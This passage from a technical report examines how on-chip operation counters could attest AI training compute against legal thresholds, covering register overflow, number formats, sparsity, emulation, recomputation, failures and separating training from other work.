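An attested total should come from a counter that starts at a known value and counts every event until someone reads it, so a late reading still includes everything. Most monitoring systems instead publish a stream of averages, which someone then has to add up.

DCGM publishes one average per second by default and can publish one as often as every tenth of a second. The chip calculates each average from all the cycles in the interval, so short bursts of work are included. Pedersen and colleagues found that DCGM averages tensor activity over 30 seconds at most, so readings should be no more than 30 seconds apart. But DCGM measures clock speed at a single instant, and in the H100 test above, the speed varied between 1,201 and 1,558 MHz. With enough readings, this has little effect on the result. In a 50-minute test on a GB200, taking a reading every 30 seconds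 changed the estimate by at most 0.22 percentage points, with 95% confidence.

Missing readings are more serious. Some developer tools need the same counters, and while they run, the operator has to pause DCGM for every chip on that machine, so DCGM publishes blank values. If blanks covered two and a half of the 100 days in the running example and the verifier counted them as zero, the total would fall just below 10^26. A strict verifier could instead count every blank as work at full speed, which would give operators a reason to avoid blanks.

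Gaps also come from multiplexing, in which several measurements take turns on the same hardware. A chip can only record certain combinations of events at once. If an operator asks for an incompatible combination, DCGM switches between the events and estimates each one from the share of time it was measured. NVIDIA's example is the V100, an older chip that cannot measure tensor activity and multiprocessor activity together. An operator who takes frequent readings in this mode will get some zeros.

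AMD's profiling tool can also collect only a limited number of counters in one pass, according to AMD's training slides, so it runs the program again for each further group. Rerunning works for a test that takes a few seconds, but it is impractical for 100 days of training. A counter for attestation therefore needs its own register that nothing else can use.

Nvidia's chips may already contain something like the running total a regulator would want. In *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026) examined a newer Nvidia interface that calculates its figures from continuously accumulating counters, so it misses no spikes. It didn't interfere with the other tools they tried. But users can read only the calculated figures, not the counters.

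### The size of the register

A b-bit register can hold 2^b different values before it overflows and restarts from zero. A 64-bit register can hold about 1.8 × 10^19. That is large for most purposes, but an H100 at its peak performs almost 10^15 BF16 operations a second. The GB200 reaches about 10^16 in Nvidia's 4-bit format, based on the rates Pedersen and colleagues give.

| Register | One step represents | Full after, at 10^15 operations a second | Full after, at 10^16 |
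|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | 1 operation | 5.1 hours | 31 minutes |
| 64 bits | 512 operations | 109 days | 11 days |
| 96 bits | 1 operation | 2.5 million years | 250,000 years |

Counting in units of 512, as AMD does, makes the register last 512 times as long. This needn't lose precision, since the instruction described earlier performs 4,096 operations, which is exactly eight units. In the running example, each chip's total would fill 36% of the register.

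Overflow is harmless as long as something reads the register before each restart and keeps the full total elsewhere. A missed reading can make the recorded total too low, because a register that has restarted once looks the same as one that has restarted twice. If a 64-bit register counted single operations, it would restart about 185 times on each chip in the running example. Missing five restarts on every chip would bring the recorded total below 10^26.

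A wider register removes the problem with very little extra circuitry. The guarantee processor design in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) sets aside 12 bytes (96 bits) for each chip's operation count, enough to hold almost 800 times 10^26. Counting active cycles takes much less space. At 1,830 MHz, a 64-bit register counting one multiprocessor's cycles would take about 320 years to overflow.

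### Counting from the programs instead

The alternative to counting in the circuits is to read the programs that the operator sends to the chip and work out how many operations they require. Petrie and Aarne list this among the possible sources for an operation count, along with performance counters and estimates from power use. Each matrix multiplication in a program has known dimensions, so the verifier can calculate its 2mkn operations directly, excluding padding. Unlike a bare count, the programs also show the number format and give some idea of what the work was for. But the verifier has to trust that the chip executed the programs it received.

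Software often gets this calculation wrong even when no one has tampered with it. The profiler built into PyTorch, a widely used AI programming library, estimates the number of operations using formulas for particular functions. In *Issues on pytorch profiler FLOPs counting with with_flops=True*, a user reports that the profiler counted many operations as zero.

Pedersen and colleagues found larger errors in Megatron-LM, Nvidia's software for training large models. One model compressed its internal data from 2,048 numbers to 512 before passing it to the next part of the network, but the software calculated the operations as if the data still had all 2,048. This overstated the work about threefold, and the software reported a utilization of 54.3% when the active cycles indicated 25.6%. For another model, the software applied the formula for one type of layer to every layer, including those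 that needed much less work.

The researchers conclude that the large disagreements consistently came from the software, not the chip's counters. That seems right for the second model, because the two figures differed by only 3–4% in similar runs after a correction. It is less clear for the first, where the corrected software figure was 18.5%, still well below the counters' 25.6%.

There is also no general method for determining what every possible program will do without running it. Many current models use different parts of the network for different tokens, so the amount and order of the work depend on the data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the operator declare each operation as the chip performs it. The guarantee processor would recompute a random sample of the results to check that the chip did the declared work. They would like this processor to have about 1/192 of the computing power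 of a Blackwell chip (the GB200's generation), enough to check one of the chip's multiprocessors.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that a chip executes around ten kernels a second and that each description takes about a kilobyte. The records for 30,000 chips over 100 days would therefore take up about 2.6 petabytes. The same chips' operation counts, at 12 bytes per chip, would take up 360 kilobytes.

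## Correct for number formats and sparsity

A counter that adds up operations gives the same total whether the numbers have 16 bits or four, and the laws don't weight operations by bit length, so a raw count needs no correction for format. An estimate based on active cycles, running time or a peak rate must account for format, because a chip performs several times as many operations per cycle in a short format as in a long one. Structured sparsity causes a similar problem, because the chip skips half of the multiplications included in the specification sheet's figure. The safest design keeps a separate tally for each format and for sparse mode, and the verifier then adds the floating-point tallies at equal weight.

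### How much the rate depends on the format

An FP4 number has one sign bit, two exponent bits and one bit for its digits. It can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 or the negative of one of these, as NVIDIA explains in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025). Multiplying two such numbers takes far less circuitry than multiplying two 32-bit numbers, but each multiplication is one operation. Chip designers use the savings to fit more multiplications into every cycle. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles the peak rate:

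| Peak rate of one chip, in trillions of operations a second | Dense | Sparse |
|---|---|---|
| H100 (Hopper generation), BF16 | 989 | 1,979 |
| H100, FP8 | 1,979 | 3,958 |
| B200 (Blackwell generation), BF16 | 2,250 | 4,500 |
| B200, FP8 | 4,500 | 9,000 |
| B200, FP4 | 9,000 | 18,000 |

NVIDIA lists sparse rates for the H100. The dense rates are half as high, according to *H100*, the University of Tübingen's reference page for users of its computing cluster. The H100 has no FP4 mode. The B200 figures are one eighth of those NVIDIA publishes for an eight-chip board.

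The doubling rule fails on newer chips. The B300, a later Blackwell chip, performs 13,500 trillion dense FP4 operations a second, three times its FP8 rate. NVIDIA's preliminary dense rates for Rubin, the next generation, are 4,000 trillion operations a second for BF16 and 17,500 trillion for FP8, about 4.4 times the BF16 rate. A verifier therefore has to look up or measure the rate for each chip and format.

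Integer arithmetic has become much slower relative to FP8 on newer chips. On the H100 and the B200, 8-bit integer arithmetic is as fast as FP8, so a developer could in principle train with integer operations, which the AI Act's definition leaves out. On the B300, integer arithmetic is 24 times slower than FP8, and on Rubin it is 70 times slower. Developers could still use integer operations to avoid the count on these two chips, but training would take far more chip time.

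Formats also change what an operator can prove with running time alone. The minimum of 11,700 H100s for 10^26 BF16 operations in 100 days falls to about 5,850 in FP8. About 1,290 B200s would be enough in FP4. An operator that wants to show it could not have crossed a threshold has to assume the fastest format its chips support, whatever format it says it used.

### What developers train in

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, showed in 2024 that a large model can be trained with FP8. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that no earlier open-source large model had used FP8 for training. Most of the arithmetic is in linear layers, which multiply the data by a matrix of parameters. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), all three matrix products in these layers (one in the forward pass and two in the backward pass) took FP8 inputs. Attention, which compares tokens with one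 another, stayed in BF16 or FP32, as did the first and last steps of the model and the component that chooses which parts of the network process each token.

Developers judge how much shorter formats harm a model by its loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. DeepSeek compared FP8 with BF16 on two models smaller than DeepSeek-V3, and the FP8 versions' loss stayed within 0.25% of the BF16 versions'. This is good but indirect evidence about DeepSeek-V3, because the comparison didn't include a BF16 copy of that model. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) warns that new FP8 methods need rigorous testing before anyone treats them as equivalent to BF16, because they may work only with the architectures and settings their developers tried.

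FP4 training followed within a year. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* describes a model with 12 billion parameters that Nvidia trained on 10 trillion tokens. NVFP4 is Nvidia's version of FP4, in which every 16 numbers share a scale factor. Nvidia kept 16% of the linear layers in BF16, because training failed when every linear layer used FP4. The model scored 62.58% on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62% for an FP8 version. It did somewhat worse on programming tasks, scoring 56.7% against 59.5%, though Nvidia suspects the gap could be noise.

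In 2026, NVIDIA used the format for much larger models. The model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) has 550 billion parameters, uses 55 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 20 trillion tokens. NVIDIA had no complete BF16 run to compare it with, so it took saved copies of the model from three points in training, trained each for another 74 billion tokens in BF16, and compared the losses. This probably understates the gap, because each BF16 branch started from a model trained in FP4.

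*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compared several FP4 methods with full BF16 runs on two smaller models. The best method reduced the loss gap by 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points relative to NVIDIA's 2025 method, but it still needed the last 15% of the layers in BF16. With every layer in FP4, training of the 8-billion-parameter model broke down after 300 billion tokens. The ranking of the methods didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, so short tests are misleading.

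| Model and training tokens | Format tested | Compared with | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek test models, 16 and 230 billion parameters, about 1 trillion tokens | FP8 | BF16 | Under 0.25% |
| NVIDIA, 12 billion parameters, 10 trillion tokens | FP4 | FP8 | Under 1% for most of training, just over 1.5% at the end |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, 550 billion parameters, 20 trillion tokens | FP4 | Short BF16 branches | Under 0.4% on average |
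| Agrusa and colleagues, 8 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | FP4 | BF16 | Under 1.2% |
| Agrusa and colleagues, 30 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | FP4 | BF16 | Under 0.81% |

Converting these small percentages into operations requires knowing how quickly the loss falls as compute grows. Suppose, purely for illustration, that doubling the operations lowers the loss by 3%. A gap of 1% is then equivalent to about a third of a doubling, so an FP4 run achieves the same loss as a BF16 run with about 79% as many operations. This would suggest that an FP4 operation contributes most of what a BF16 operation does, and far more than the quarter that its length in bits would imply.

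#### How much of the work is in the short format

The label "FP4-trained" gives little information about the share of a model's operations that use FP4. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), which describes a model with 120.6 billion parameters, lists the format for each type of layer. Most linear layers use FP4, one type uses an 8-bit format, and the rest use BF16, including the last 15% of the network.

The published layer sizes give a rough estimate of each format's share of the operations. Matrix multiplications use about 12.2 billion parameters per token, of which about 8.2 billion are in FP4 layers, 1.1 billion in 8-bit layers and 2.9 billion in BF16 layers. Each parameter requires the same number of operations, so about 67% of the operations are in FP4, 9% in the 8-bit format and 24% in BF16. The true FP4 share is probably a little lower, because the estimate omits some extra BF16 layers that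 predict several tokens ahead.

Each format's share can also change during training. NVIDIA describes software for the H100 that automatically switches between FP8 and 16-bit arithmetic, layer by layer. NVIDIA also suggests moving from FP4 to BF16 near the end of training to recover some of the quality lost by using FP4. A verifier who sampled the formats in only one week could therefore get the wrong shares for the whole run.

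Public information often doesn't show which number format a model was trained in. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) could identify the format of only 272 of 837 notable models. The first models trained in a new format tended to be among the largest of their year, often in the top 10% by compute. So the models closest to the legal thresholds are also the most likely to use an unfamiliar format.

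### Reading cycles at the wrong rate

Suppose two thirds of the 1.03 × 10^26 operations in the running example are in FP8 and one third are in BF16. Each multiprocessor performs 8,192 operations per active cycle in FP8 and 4,096 in BF16, so the same number of operations takes half as many cycles in FP8.

If the verifier converts all active cycles at the BF16 rate, it counts the BF16 third correctly as 0.34 × 10^26 operations, but it also counts the FP8 part as 0.34 × 10^26 instead of 0.68 × 10^26. The total comes to 0.68 × 10^26, so the model appears to be well below the states' threshold. Because the running example is only 2.5% above 10^26, running about 5% of the operations in FP8 would be enough to make it appear below the threshold.

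Converting everything at the FP8 rate produces the opposite error, a total of 1.37 × 10^26. In general, the verifier reads

C_read = Σ C_f × (R / r_f)

where C_f is the number of operations in format f, r_f is the chip's true rate in that format, and R is the rate that the verifier assumed for all of them. The result is right only if every r_f equals R.

The error grows with shorter formats. With the format shares estimated for Nemotron 3 Super and the rates of a B200, converting at the BF16 rate would count only 45% of the operations, or 0.46 × 10^26 for a run of 1.03 × 10^26.

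An operator could deliberately declare FP8 work as BF16, so the counter should take the format from the instructions that the matrix unit executes, not from the operator's description. An instruction can involve more than one format, since a matrix unit may multiply FP8 numbers and add the products at higher precision. The simplest rule is to classify each instruction by the format of the numbers it multiplies, which also determines the speed.

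The estimate from hardware use can also be too high when a developer switches to FP8. A developer that assumed the switch doubles the speed, and multiplied the FP8 peak by its usual 40% utilization, would overstate its total. *Low precision training*, a technical page on 8-bit training, reports that real speed-ups on the H100 fall well short of twofold. It reports the worst result for DeepSeek's method, which gives small groups of numbers their own scale factors, because the H100 has no circuits for that.

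#### Arithmetic that short formats add

Short formats also add some operations. DeepSeek found that the matrix unit on the H800, a version of the H100, kept only about 14 bits when adding up FP8 products. DeepSeek's software therefore moves each running total to the chip's ordinary units after every 128 multiply-accumulates, and those units scale it and add it at full precision. This adds about two operations to the 256 in those multiply-accumulates, or 0.8%.

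In NVFP4, the matrix unit itself multiplies each partial result by the scale factors of the two blocks of 16 numbers. This adds one or two multiplications to every 32 ordinary operations, or 3–6%. A counter that adds a fixed number per instruction would presumably omit these multiplications, and the formula based on parameters and tokens omits them too. Read literally, the laws include them, and even 3% is more than the running example's distance from the threshold. The counter's specification should therefore state whether to include them.

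Some FP4 methods also multiply the data by a small fixed matrix before rounding. This mixes the numbers in each block, so that a single very large value causes less error. If the main matrix has 4,096 columns, a fixed matrix of size 16 adds about 0.4% to the operations in a multiplication for each input treated this way. The size of 128 that Agrusa and colleagues used adds about 3%. The counter would include these operations because they are ordinary multiplications and additions.

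### Sparse multiplication

Structured sparsity works on a matrix in which at least two of every four neighbouring values are zero. The chip stores the other two values and their positions, and fetches only the matching values from the second matrix. For the earlier example of two matrices of size 4,096, it produces the same result by executing 69 billion operations instead of 137 billion.

A counter could record either number. NVIDIA's specifications use the larger one, which the company calls the "effective" rate, so the sparse peaks are twice the dense ones for most formats. If the running example used sparse mode for the forward pass, which is a third of the work, the total would be 1.03 × 10^26 by the effective count and 0.85 × 10^26 by the executed count. The legal texts don't specify which count applies.

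The executed count seems better for attestation because it measures what the chip did and is harder to distort. Software can split any dense matrix into two sparse ones, each with half of the values, multiply them separately and add the results. The chip executes about 137 billion operations either way, but splitting would double the effective count to 275 billion.

The effective count may be the better measure, though, when the pattern of zeros keeps changing during training, because every parameter then gets some training and counting half the operations may understate what the model gained. If the zeros stay in the same places throughout, the model is in effect smaller, and the executed count describes it well. With a separate tally of sparse operations, the hardware doesn't have to be designed around either count, since the verifier can double the tally to get the effective count.

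Specification sheets are another source of mistakes. A developer who multiplies the H100's sparse BF16 peak by a utilization measured against the dense peak gets 2.05 × 10^26 operations for the running example, twice the correct count. Halving the sparse figure gives the right dense peak for the H100 but not for the B300 in FP4, where the sparse rate is 18,000 trillion operations a second and the dense rate is 13,500 trillion.

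#### Mixture-of-experts models are different

People also call mixture-of-experts models "sparse". In these models, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and each token goes through only a few of them. In Nemotron 3 Super, a token uses 22 of the 512 experts in a layer, and 12.7 billion of the model's 120.6 billion parameters overall. The chip never starts the multiplications for the other experts. Those it performs can be ordinary dense multiplications, so a counter needs no special mode for them.

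Here the estimate from the model's size could be wrong. Nemotron 3 Super trained on 25 trillion tokens. With only the 12.7 billion parameters each token uses, the formula gives 6 × 12.7 × 10^9 × 25 × 10^12, or about 1.9 × 10^24 operations. With all 120.6 billion parameters, it gives 1.8 × 10^25, which would wrongly put the model above the European threshold. A count from the chips would reveal this mistake.

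### Emulation

Sometimes a program needs more precision than the fast circuits offer. It can then split each long number into several short ones, multiply the pieces and add up the results. If a = a₁ + a₂ and b = b₁ + b₂, then

a × b = a₁b₁ + a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ + a₂b₂

so one long multiplication becomes four short ones. An FP32 number has 24 significant bits and a BF16 number has eight, so a full split produces three pieces for each number and nine multiplications. Programs can often leave out the smallest products.

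Emulating high-precision operations with many low-precision ones on the matrix units can be faster than using the chip's own high-precision circuits. For Rubin, NVIDIA gives a peak of 400 trillion FP32 operations a second by emulation and 130 trillion on the ordinary units. For FP64, the figures are 200 trillion and 33 trillion. These rates count finished high-precision operations, while a counter in the matrix unit would count every low-precision operation used to emulate them.

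The counter would therefore overstate the mathematics in the program. Suppose a model needs 0.98 × 10^26 operations, and the developer emulates some of them with nine BF16 operations each. Emulating 0.26% of them would bring the count to 10^26. Large training runs probably use little emulation, since the trend is towards lower precision, but a developer close to a threshold should keep records of it. A tally by format won't reveal emulation, because the BF16 operations it uses look like any others.

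Emulation in the other direction would be more worrying for a regulator because it could hide work, but it would make training many times slower. A program can pack two small integers into one long number and multiply both by a third integer in a single operation. The H100's matrix units perform only 67 trillion operations a second on 64-bit numbers, compared with 1,979 trillion in dense FP8. The program would have to pack about 30 results into each operation to match the speed of FP8, and a 64-bit number doesn't have room for that many.

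### Three ways to add up the formats

The simplest total is a raw count, in which every operation counts as one regardless of the length of its number format. This fits the laws best and matches Heim and Koessler's definition, which does not distinguish between integer and floating-point operations. A raw count slightly favours long formats, because a developer just below a threshold gets somewhat more out of each BF16 operation than each FP4 operation. The incentive is weak, since at peak rates a B200 takes four times as long to perform the same number of operations in BF16 as in FP4.

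A bigger drawback is that a fixed threshold gets easier to reach as formats get shorter. At 40% of their FP4 peak, 30,000 B200s would reach 10^26 operations in 11 days, compared with 98 days for the H100s in the running example. More developers will cross the threshold without spending more, and legislators may eventually want to raise it.

A sum that weights each operation by its length in bits would slow this down. It is modelled on Total Processing Performance (TPP), which the United States uses in its export controls to decide which chips need a licence. TPP is a chip's peak rate in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length of the operation in bits. It uses dense rates and the format that gives the highest result. For the H100, BF16 gives 989 × 16 and FP8 gives 1,979 × 8, both about 15,800. For the B200, all three formats in the table above give 36,000.

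That makes sense for export controls, which should measure how powerful a chip is without letting the seller change the result by quoting a different format. Even there, different formats no longer give the same score on newer chips. Rubin scores 64,000 in BF16 but 140,000 in FP8 and FP4.

TPP measures speed, so to apply the idea to training, the verifier would multiply each operation by its bit length and add up the results. To compare the total with a threshold written for 16-bit operations, the verifier would divide it by 16. With two thirds of the work in FP8, the running example comes to 0.68 × 10^26. This matches the number in the conversion error above because on the H100 an operation with half the bits also takes half the cycles.

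Under a bit-weighted threshold, a developer could perform four times as many operations in FP4 as in BF16 before reaching the limit. If each FP4 operation is worth about 80% of a BF16 operation, as in the earlier illustration, the developer gets roughly three times as much useful training under the same threshold. Nothing in the European or state definitions supports giving FP4 operations less weight.

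| | Running example, all BF16 | Running example, two thirds FP8 | What it rewards | Fit with the laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw count | 1.03 × 10^26 | 1.03 × 10^26 | Long formats, slightly | Good, if integer operations are separate |
| Separate tallies | 1.03 × 10^26 in BF16 | 0.34 × 10^26 in BF16 and 0.68 × 10^26 in FP8 | Depends on how the verifier adds them | Good, because the verifier can calculate each legal total |
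| Bit-weighted sum, divided by 16 | 1.03 × 10^26 | 0.68 × 10^26 | Short formats, strongly | Poor |

Separate tallies are best because the verifier can calculate the other two totals from them but cannot recover the tallies from either total.

The extra storage is trivial, since eight formats, each with a dense and a sparse tally of 12 bytes, take up 192 bytes per chip, or about 5.8 megabytes for all 30,000 chips. Confidentiality is a more serious objection, because the tallies reveal part of the training method, which many developers don't publish. The chip could avoid this by adding up the tallies itself and signing only a floating-point total and an integer total.

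But the verifier could then no longer check the count precisely against active cycles, because the expected number of cycles depends on the format. In the running example, it falls from 6.3 × 10^15 per multiprocessor to about 4.2 × 10^15 if two thirds of the work is in FP8. If a chip reported only BF16 operations but 4.2 × 10^15 cycles, either its counter would be faulty or its operator would have tampered with it.

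## Separate training work from idle, repeated and other work

A signed count shows how many operations a chip executed, but the laws apply to the number used to train a model. The two can differ by a third or more, because chips repeat calculations to save memory, redo work after failures and run unrelated jobs. Chips are also idle much of the time, which doesn't affect the count but makes estimates from chip-hours unreliable. A verifier therefore needs the operator's records as well as the count, and has to decide which deductions to accept.

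### Time without arithmetic

At the peak BF16 rate, the running example's 72 million chip-hours would produce 2.56 × 10^26 operations, but the model needed 1.03 × 10^26, about 40% of that. Chip-hours alone therefore determine the total only to within a factor of 2.5, and many clusters run below 40% utilization. Pedersen and colleagues found that training jobs on a collection of Nvidia's internal clusters averaged an MFU of about 20% over two weeks. At that rate, the same 72 million chip-hours would produce 0.51 × 10^26 operations.

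Every training step includes some waiting. The matrix units stop when data arrives late from memory, and chips that finish early wait for the slowest one before they all combine their results.

In most large training runs, every chip has to work at the same time, so one broken chip stops the whole job and leaves thousands of others idle. Some faults trigger no alarm. *Mycroft* (2025), which describes a tool for tracing such faults, explains that a data exchange between chips can get stuck and leave them idle until somebody notices.

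In one early case, Meta's Llama 3 training run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). Hardware caused 78% of them. Meta still spent over 90% of the time on effective training. It also reported that throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day, because midday heat slowed the chips. This variation is almost as large as the 2.5% gap between the running example and the states' threshold.

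Newer reports show that the share of time spent training depends heavily on the cluster's size and management. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) describe a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 chips that achieved 95–97% effective training time. At 100,000 chips, they expect a failure every 18 minutes. A full restart can take up to 10 minutes, leaving as little as 8 minutes of training out of every 18. To reduce this loss, they divide the chips into groups of several thousand and restart only the group with the fault while the others continue.

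The AI company Reflection had more trouble with a smaller cluster. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes 21.9 days of pre-training on 6,144 chips, with 103 recoveries. The median recovery took 9.7 minutes, but the chips then took another 34 minutes to return to 90% of their normal utilization. For 1.7 of the 21.9 days, Reflection used the cluster for something else.

| Training job | Chips | Interruptions | Time spent on effective training |
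|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 | 16,384 | 419 in 54 days | Over 90% |
| Meta, recurring job | About 32,000 | 2.3 a day per 1,000 servers | 95–97% |
| Reflection, Beam | 6,144 | 103 recoveries in 21.9 days | 77% |
| Meta, full restarts (estimate) | 100,000 | One every 18 minutes | 44% |
| Meta, restarts by group | About 98,000 | One every 18 minutes | 80% |

Developers often quote a utilization that leaves out some of this lost time. Reflection reports an MFU of 21% for steady running and 18% for all the steps that the chips executed, including the slow ones after each restart. Neither figure covers the hours when no steps ran. At peak, Beam's chips could have performed 2.6 × 10^25 operations in 21.9 days, and 18% of that is 4.7 × 10^24. The formula based on parameters and tokens gives only 3.3 × 10^24. Multiplying the hardware estimate by the 77% as well, to account for the hours without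 steps, reduces it to 3.6 × 10^24, which is within 9% of the formula's result.

The same mistake would matter in the running example. If the 40% described only the hours spent training, and training took up 97% of the 100 days, the total would be 0.99 × 10^26, just below the states' threshold. A signed count of operations avoids the problem because an idle chip adds nothing to it.

### Two measures of utilization

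The count can still be too high, because it includes operations that the model's mathematics did not require. Engineers describe the difference with two ratios:

MFU = operations required / (N × L × H)

HFU = operations executed / (N × L × H)

N × L × H is again the number of operations the chips could have done at peak. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) defines the required operations as those of one forward and one backward pass, regardless of the software or hardware. The executed operations also include any that the chips repeated.

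A counter on the chip can supply hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) but not model FLOP utilization (MFU). A regulator who wants the number of operations the model required therefore has to ask the developer for information that the count was meant to replace.

Developers also define the required operations differently. Most count 6 operations per parameter per token. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) adds the operations that compare tokens with one another, which come to 12 × layers × width × text length per token. Width is how many numbers represent a token inside the model. If the trillion-parameter model in the running example had 128 layers, a width of 25,600 and texts of 8,192 tokens, this would add about 5%.

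Reflection leaves this work out when it calculates MFU. The work was only about 2% of the total in pre-training, but Beam later trained on sequences of up to 512,000 tokens, and its MFU fell to 7.7%. Some of that fall probably comes from arithmetic that Reflection's definition omits but a counter would record.

### Repeated forward passes

The largest regular source of extra operations is recomputation. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, and storing all of them takes a lot of memory. With full recomputation, the software keeps only a few and runs the forward pass again to recover the rest. *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training* (2024) notes that this doubles the time spent on forward passes.

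For P parameters and D tokens, the repeated forward pass adds 2 × P × D operations to the usual 6 × P × D. The chips therefore execute 8 × P × D, a third more than training required. In the running example, the count would be 1.37 × 10^26 instead of 1.03 × 10^26, and an MFU of 40% would correspond to an HFU of 53%. That model exceeds the states' threshold of 10^26 either way, but any model that needed between 0.75 and 1.0 × 10^26 operations would appear to exceed it only because of the repeated work. For example, a model that needed 0.8 × 10^26 would produce a count of 1.07 × 10^26.

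Software can also repeat just part of the forward pass. If it repeats a share r, then

operations required = operations executed × 6 / (6 + 2r).

A selective method repeats only the steps whose results take a lot of memory to store but little arithmetic to recompute. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* gives the ratio of executed to required operations for this method as about 1 + s/(6h), where s is the text length in tokens and h is the model's width. For texts of 2,048 tokens and a width of 12,288, the method adds about 3% to the required operations.

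A verifier can't apply one correction to a whole model, because r can change between training stages. Reflection used no recomputation in Beam's pre-training and full recomputation in its reinforcement learning on long texts.

The correction also gives operators a way to cheat. If the verifier accepts an unchecked claim of full recomputation, it deducts a quarter of the count. A developer that executed 1.3 × 10^26 operations without repeating anything could then report 0.98 × 10^26.

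*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives a similar example, in which an operator declares a run of 10^25 operations but the chips have executed 1.5 × 10^25. One extra forward pass would explain a total of 1.33 × 10^25, and the operator would have to account for the rest. Scher and Thiergart warn that an operator could use such a gap for forbidden work. In the running example, the gap is 0.34 × 10^26 operations, enough to train a second model with more than three times the European threshold.

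### Work lost to failures

Training software saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals. After a failure, the job restarts from the last checkpoint and repeats the steps since then. The counter records those steps twice, although only one attempt contributes to the final model.

At Meta's rate of 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, and with eight chips to a server, the running example would have about 860 interruptions in 100 days. If the software saved a checkpoint every ten minutes, each interruption would lose five minutes of work on average, for a total of three days, or 3% of the run. Subtracting 3% from a count of 1.03 × 10^26 would put it just below the states' threshold, so somebody would have to decide whether lost steps count as training compute, which the state laws don't specify.

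Beam may have lost more. For about five of the 21.9 days, its chips were not running training steps that survived. Other uses of the cluster took 1.7 days, and 103 recoveries of typical length took about 17 hours. The remaining 2.6 days went to longer outages and to steps that were executed and then lost. If those 2.6 days were all lost steps, a counter would have recorded about 15% more training work than survived. The true figure must be lower because several power failures stopped the entire fleet.

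Chips sometimes also produce wrong results without any error message. Google expected this to affect training every week or two when it trained its largest Gemini model, according to *Gemini* (2023). To find the faulty chips, it repeated calculations to check whether the results differed, and ran test programs on idle machines. At Meta, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions involving numerical errors to seven servers, in investigations that took hours to days.

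Hardware stress tests add real operations that don't train the model, but these are probably a small share of the total. Reflection stress-tests every repaired or newly installed machine for 2 to 2.5 hours before using it. If all 30,000 chips in the running example ran these tests at full speed for 2.5 hours, the count would rise by 0.26%.

### Work for other purposes

Inference, evaluations, abandoned experiments and scientific simulations can make up any share of what a chip does. The arithmetic is neither idle nor repeated, but it may not belong in the model's total. Beam gives an idea of how much work surrounds a single model:

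- The main reinforcement learning run used about 10,500 chips for four weeks, more than twice the chip-time of pre-training. About 80% of its resources ran inference, in which the model produced over 100 million attempts at tasks, known as rollouts.
- A separate model judged some of those attempts.
- Another model transcribed scanned documents into text for pre-training.
- Reflection trained smaller models to decide which data to use, and its analysis of how behaviour changes in reinforcement learning covers 318 post-training runs.
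- In each rack of 72 chips, 64 worked on the main job. The other eight served as spares and ran lower-priority jobs in the meantime.

The legal categories don't always fit this work. The European rules describe synthetic data roughly as training data produced by running a model. Transcribing a scanned textbook with a model fits that description, but few engineers would call the result synthetic data.

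An operation counter can't separate training from other work because both consist of the same arithmetic. Scher and Thiergart give this as the basic reason training is hard to recognize at the chip level. The tallies for each number format offer a weak hint, since many simulations need 64-bit numbers, but a program can emulate those with shorter ones.

Rollouts are especially difficult to distinguish from other work. Reflection generated them by running Beam on SGLang, a program that companies also use to serve models to customers. A chip generating rollouts can therefore run the same model and software as a chip answering customers. The difference is whether the answers are later used to update the parameters, and that update may happen on another chip.

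An operation's purpose can change after the chip has signed the count. Suppose a company uses a model to answer customers' questions in March, saves the answers, and trains a new model on them in June. Under European rules, the forward passes from March may then count toward the new model's total because they generated private synthetic data, but no counter could have recorded that use in March.

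### What the operator's records add

The simplest addition is to have the operator label each job with its purpose before it starts. The chip then keeps a subtotal for that job and signs it with the label. The subtotals must add up to the chip's total, so the operator can't later move work from "pre-training" to "customer service" without contradicting the signed record. However, the chip signs whatever label the operator declares, so this doesn't prevent an operator from declaring a false one at the start.

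Job records make a false label harder to maintain. If each step in the running example processes 50 million tokens, the run has 342,000 steps, each taking about 25 seconds and 3 × 10^20 operations. If the operator's log shows that the run went back 500 steps after a failure, the chips' combined count should include an extra 1.5 × 10^23 operations at that time. An operator who invented the failure to hide other work would have to make the log match the signed readings from every chip involved.

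Large developers already keep much of this information for their own use. Reflection's software marks each phase of training with the machine, the chip's place in the job and the step number. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes the resulting slowdown as negligible. Staff also recorded every failure and restart in a shared logbook. The pre-training data was in its final order before training started, with the source of every passage noted. A signed count would give an outsider something to compare these records with.

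Scher and Thiergart propose a fuller registry of training transcripts like those in Shavit's method, and think operators could set one up in less than a year. But the registry would contain the developer's most valuable secrets, so they propose letting verifiers use it only in ways that don't reveal its contents, such as inside a data centre that both sides trust.

#### Counting backward passes

A description of the program's structure, such as the declarations of each operation that Petrie and Aarne suggest, could solve most of the recomputation problem. Recomputation repeats the forward pass but leaves the backward pass unchanged, and the backward pass makes up two thirds of the required operations. So if B is the number of operations in backward passes, then

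operations required ≈ 1.5 × B.

In the running example, B is 0.68 × 10^26 and the formula gives 1.03 × 10^26, with or without recomputation. The rest of the count must be repeated forward passes, inference or some other job.

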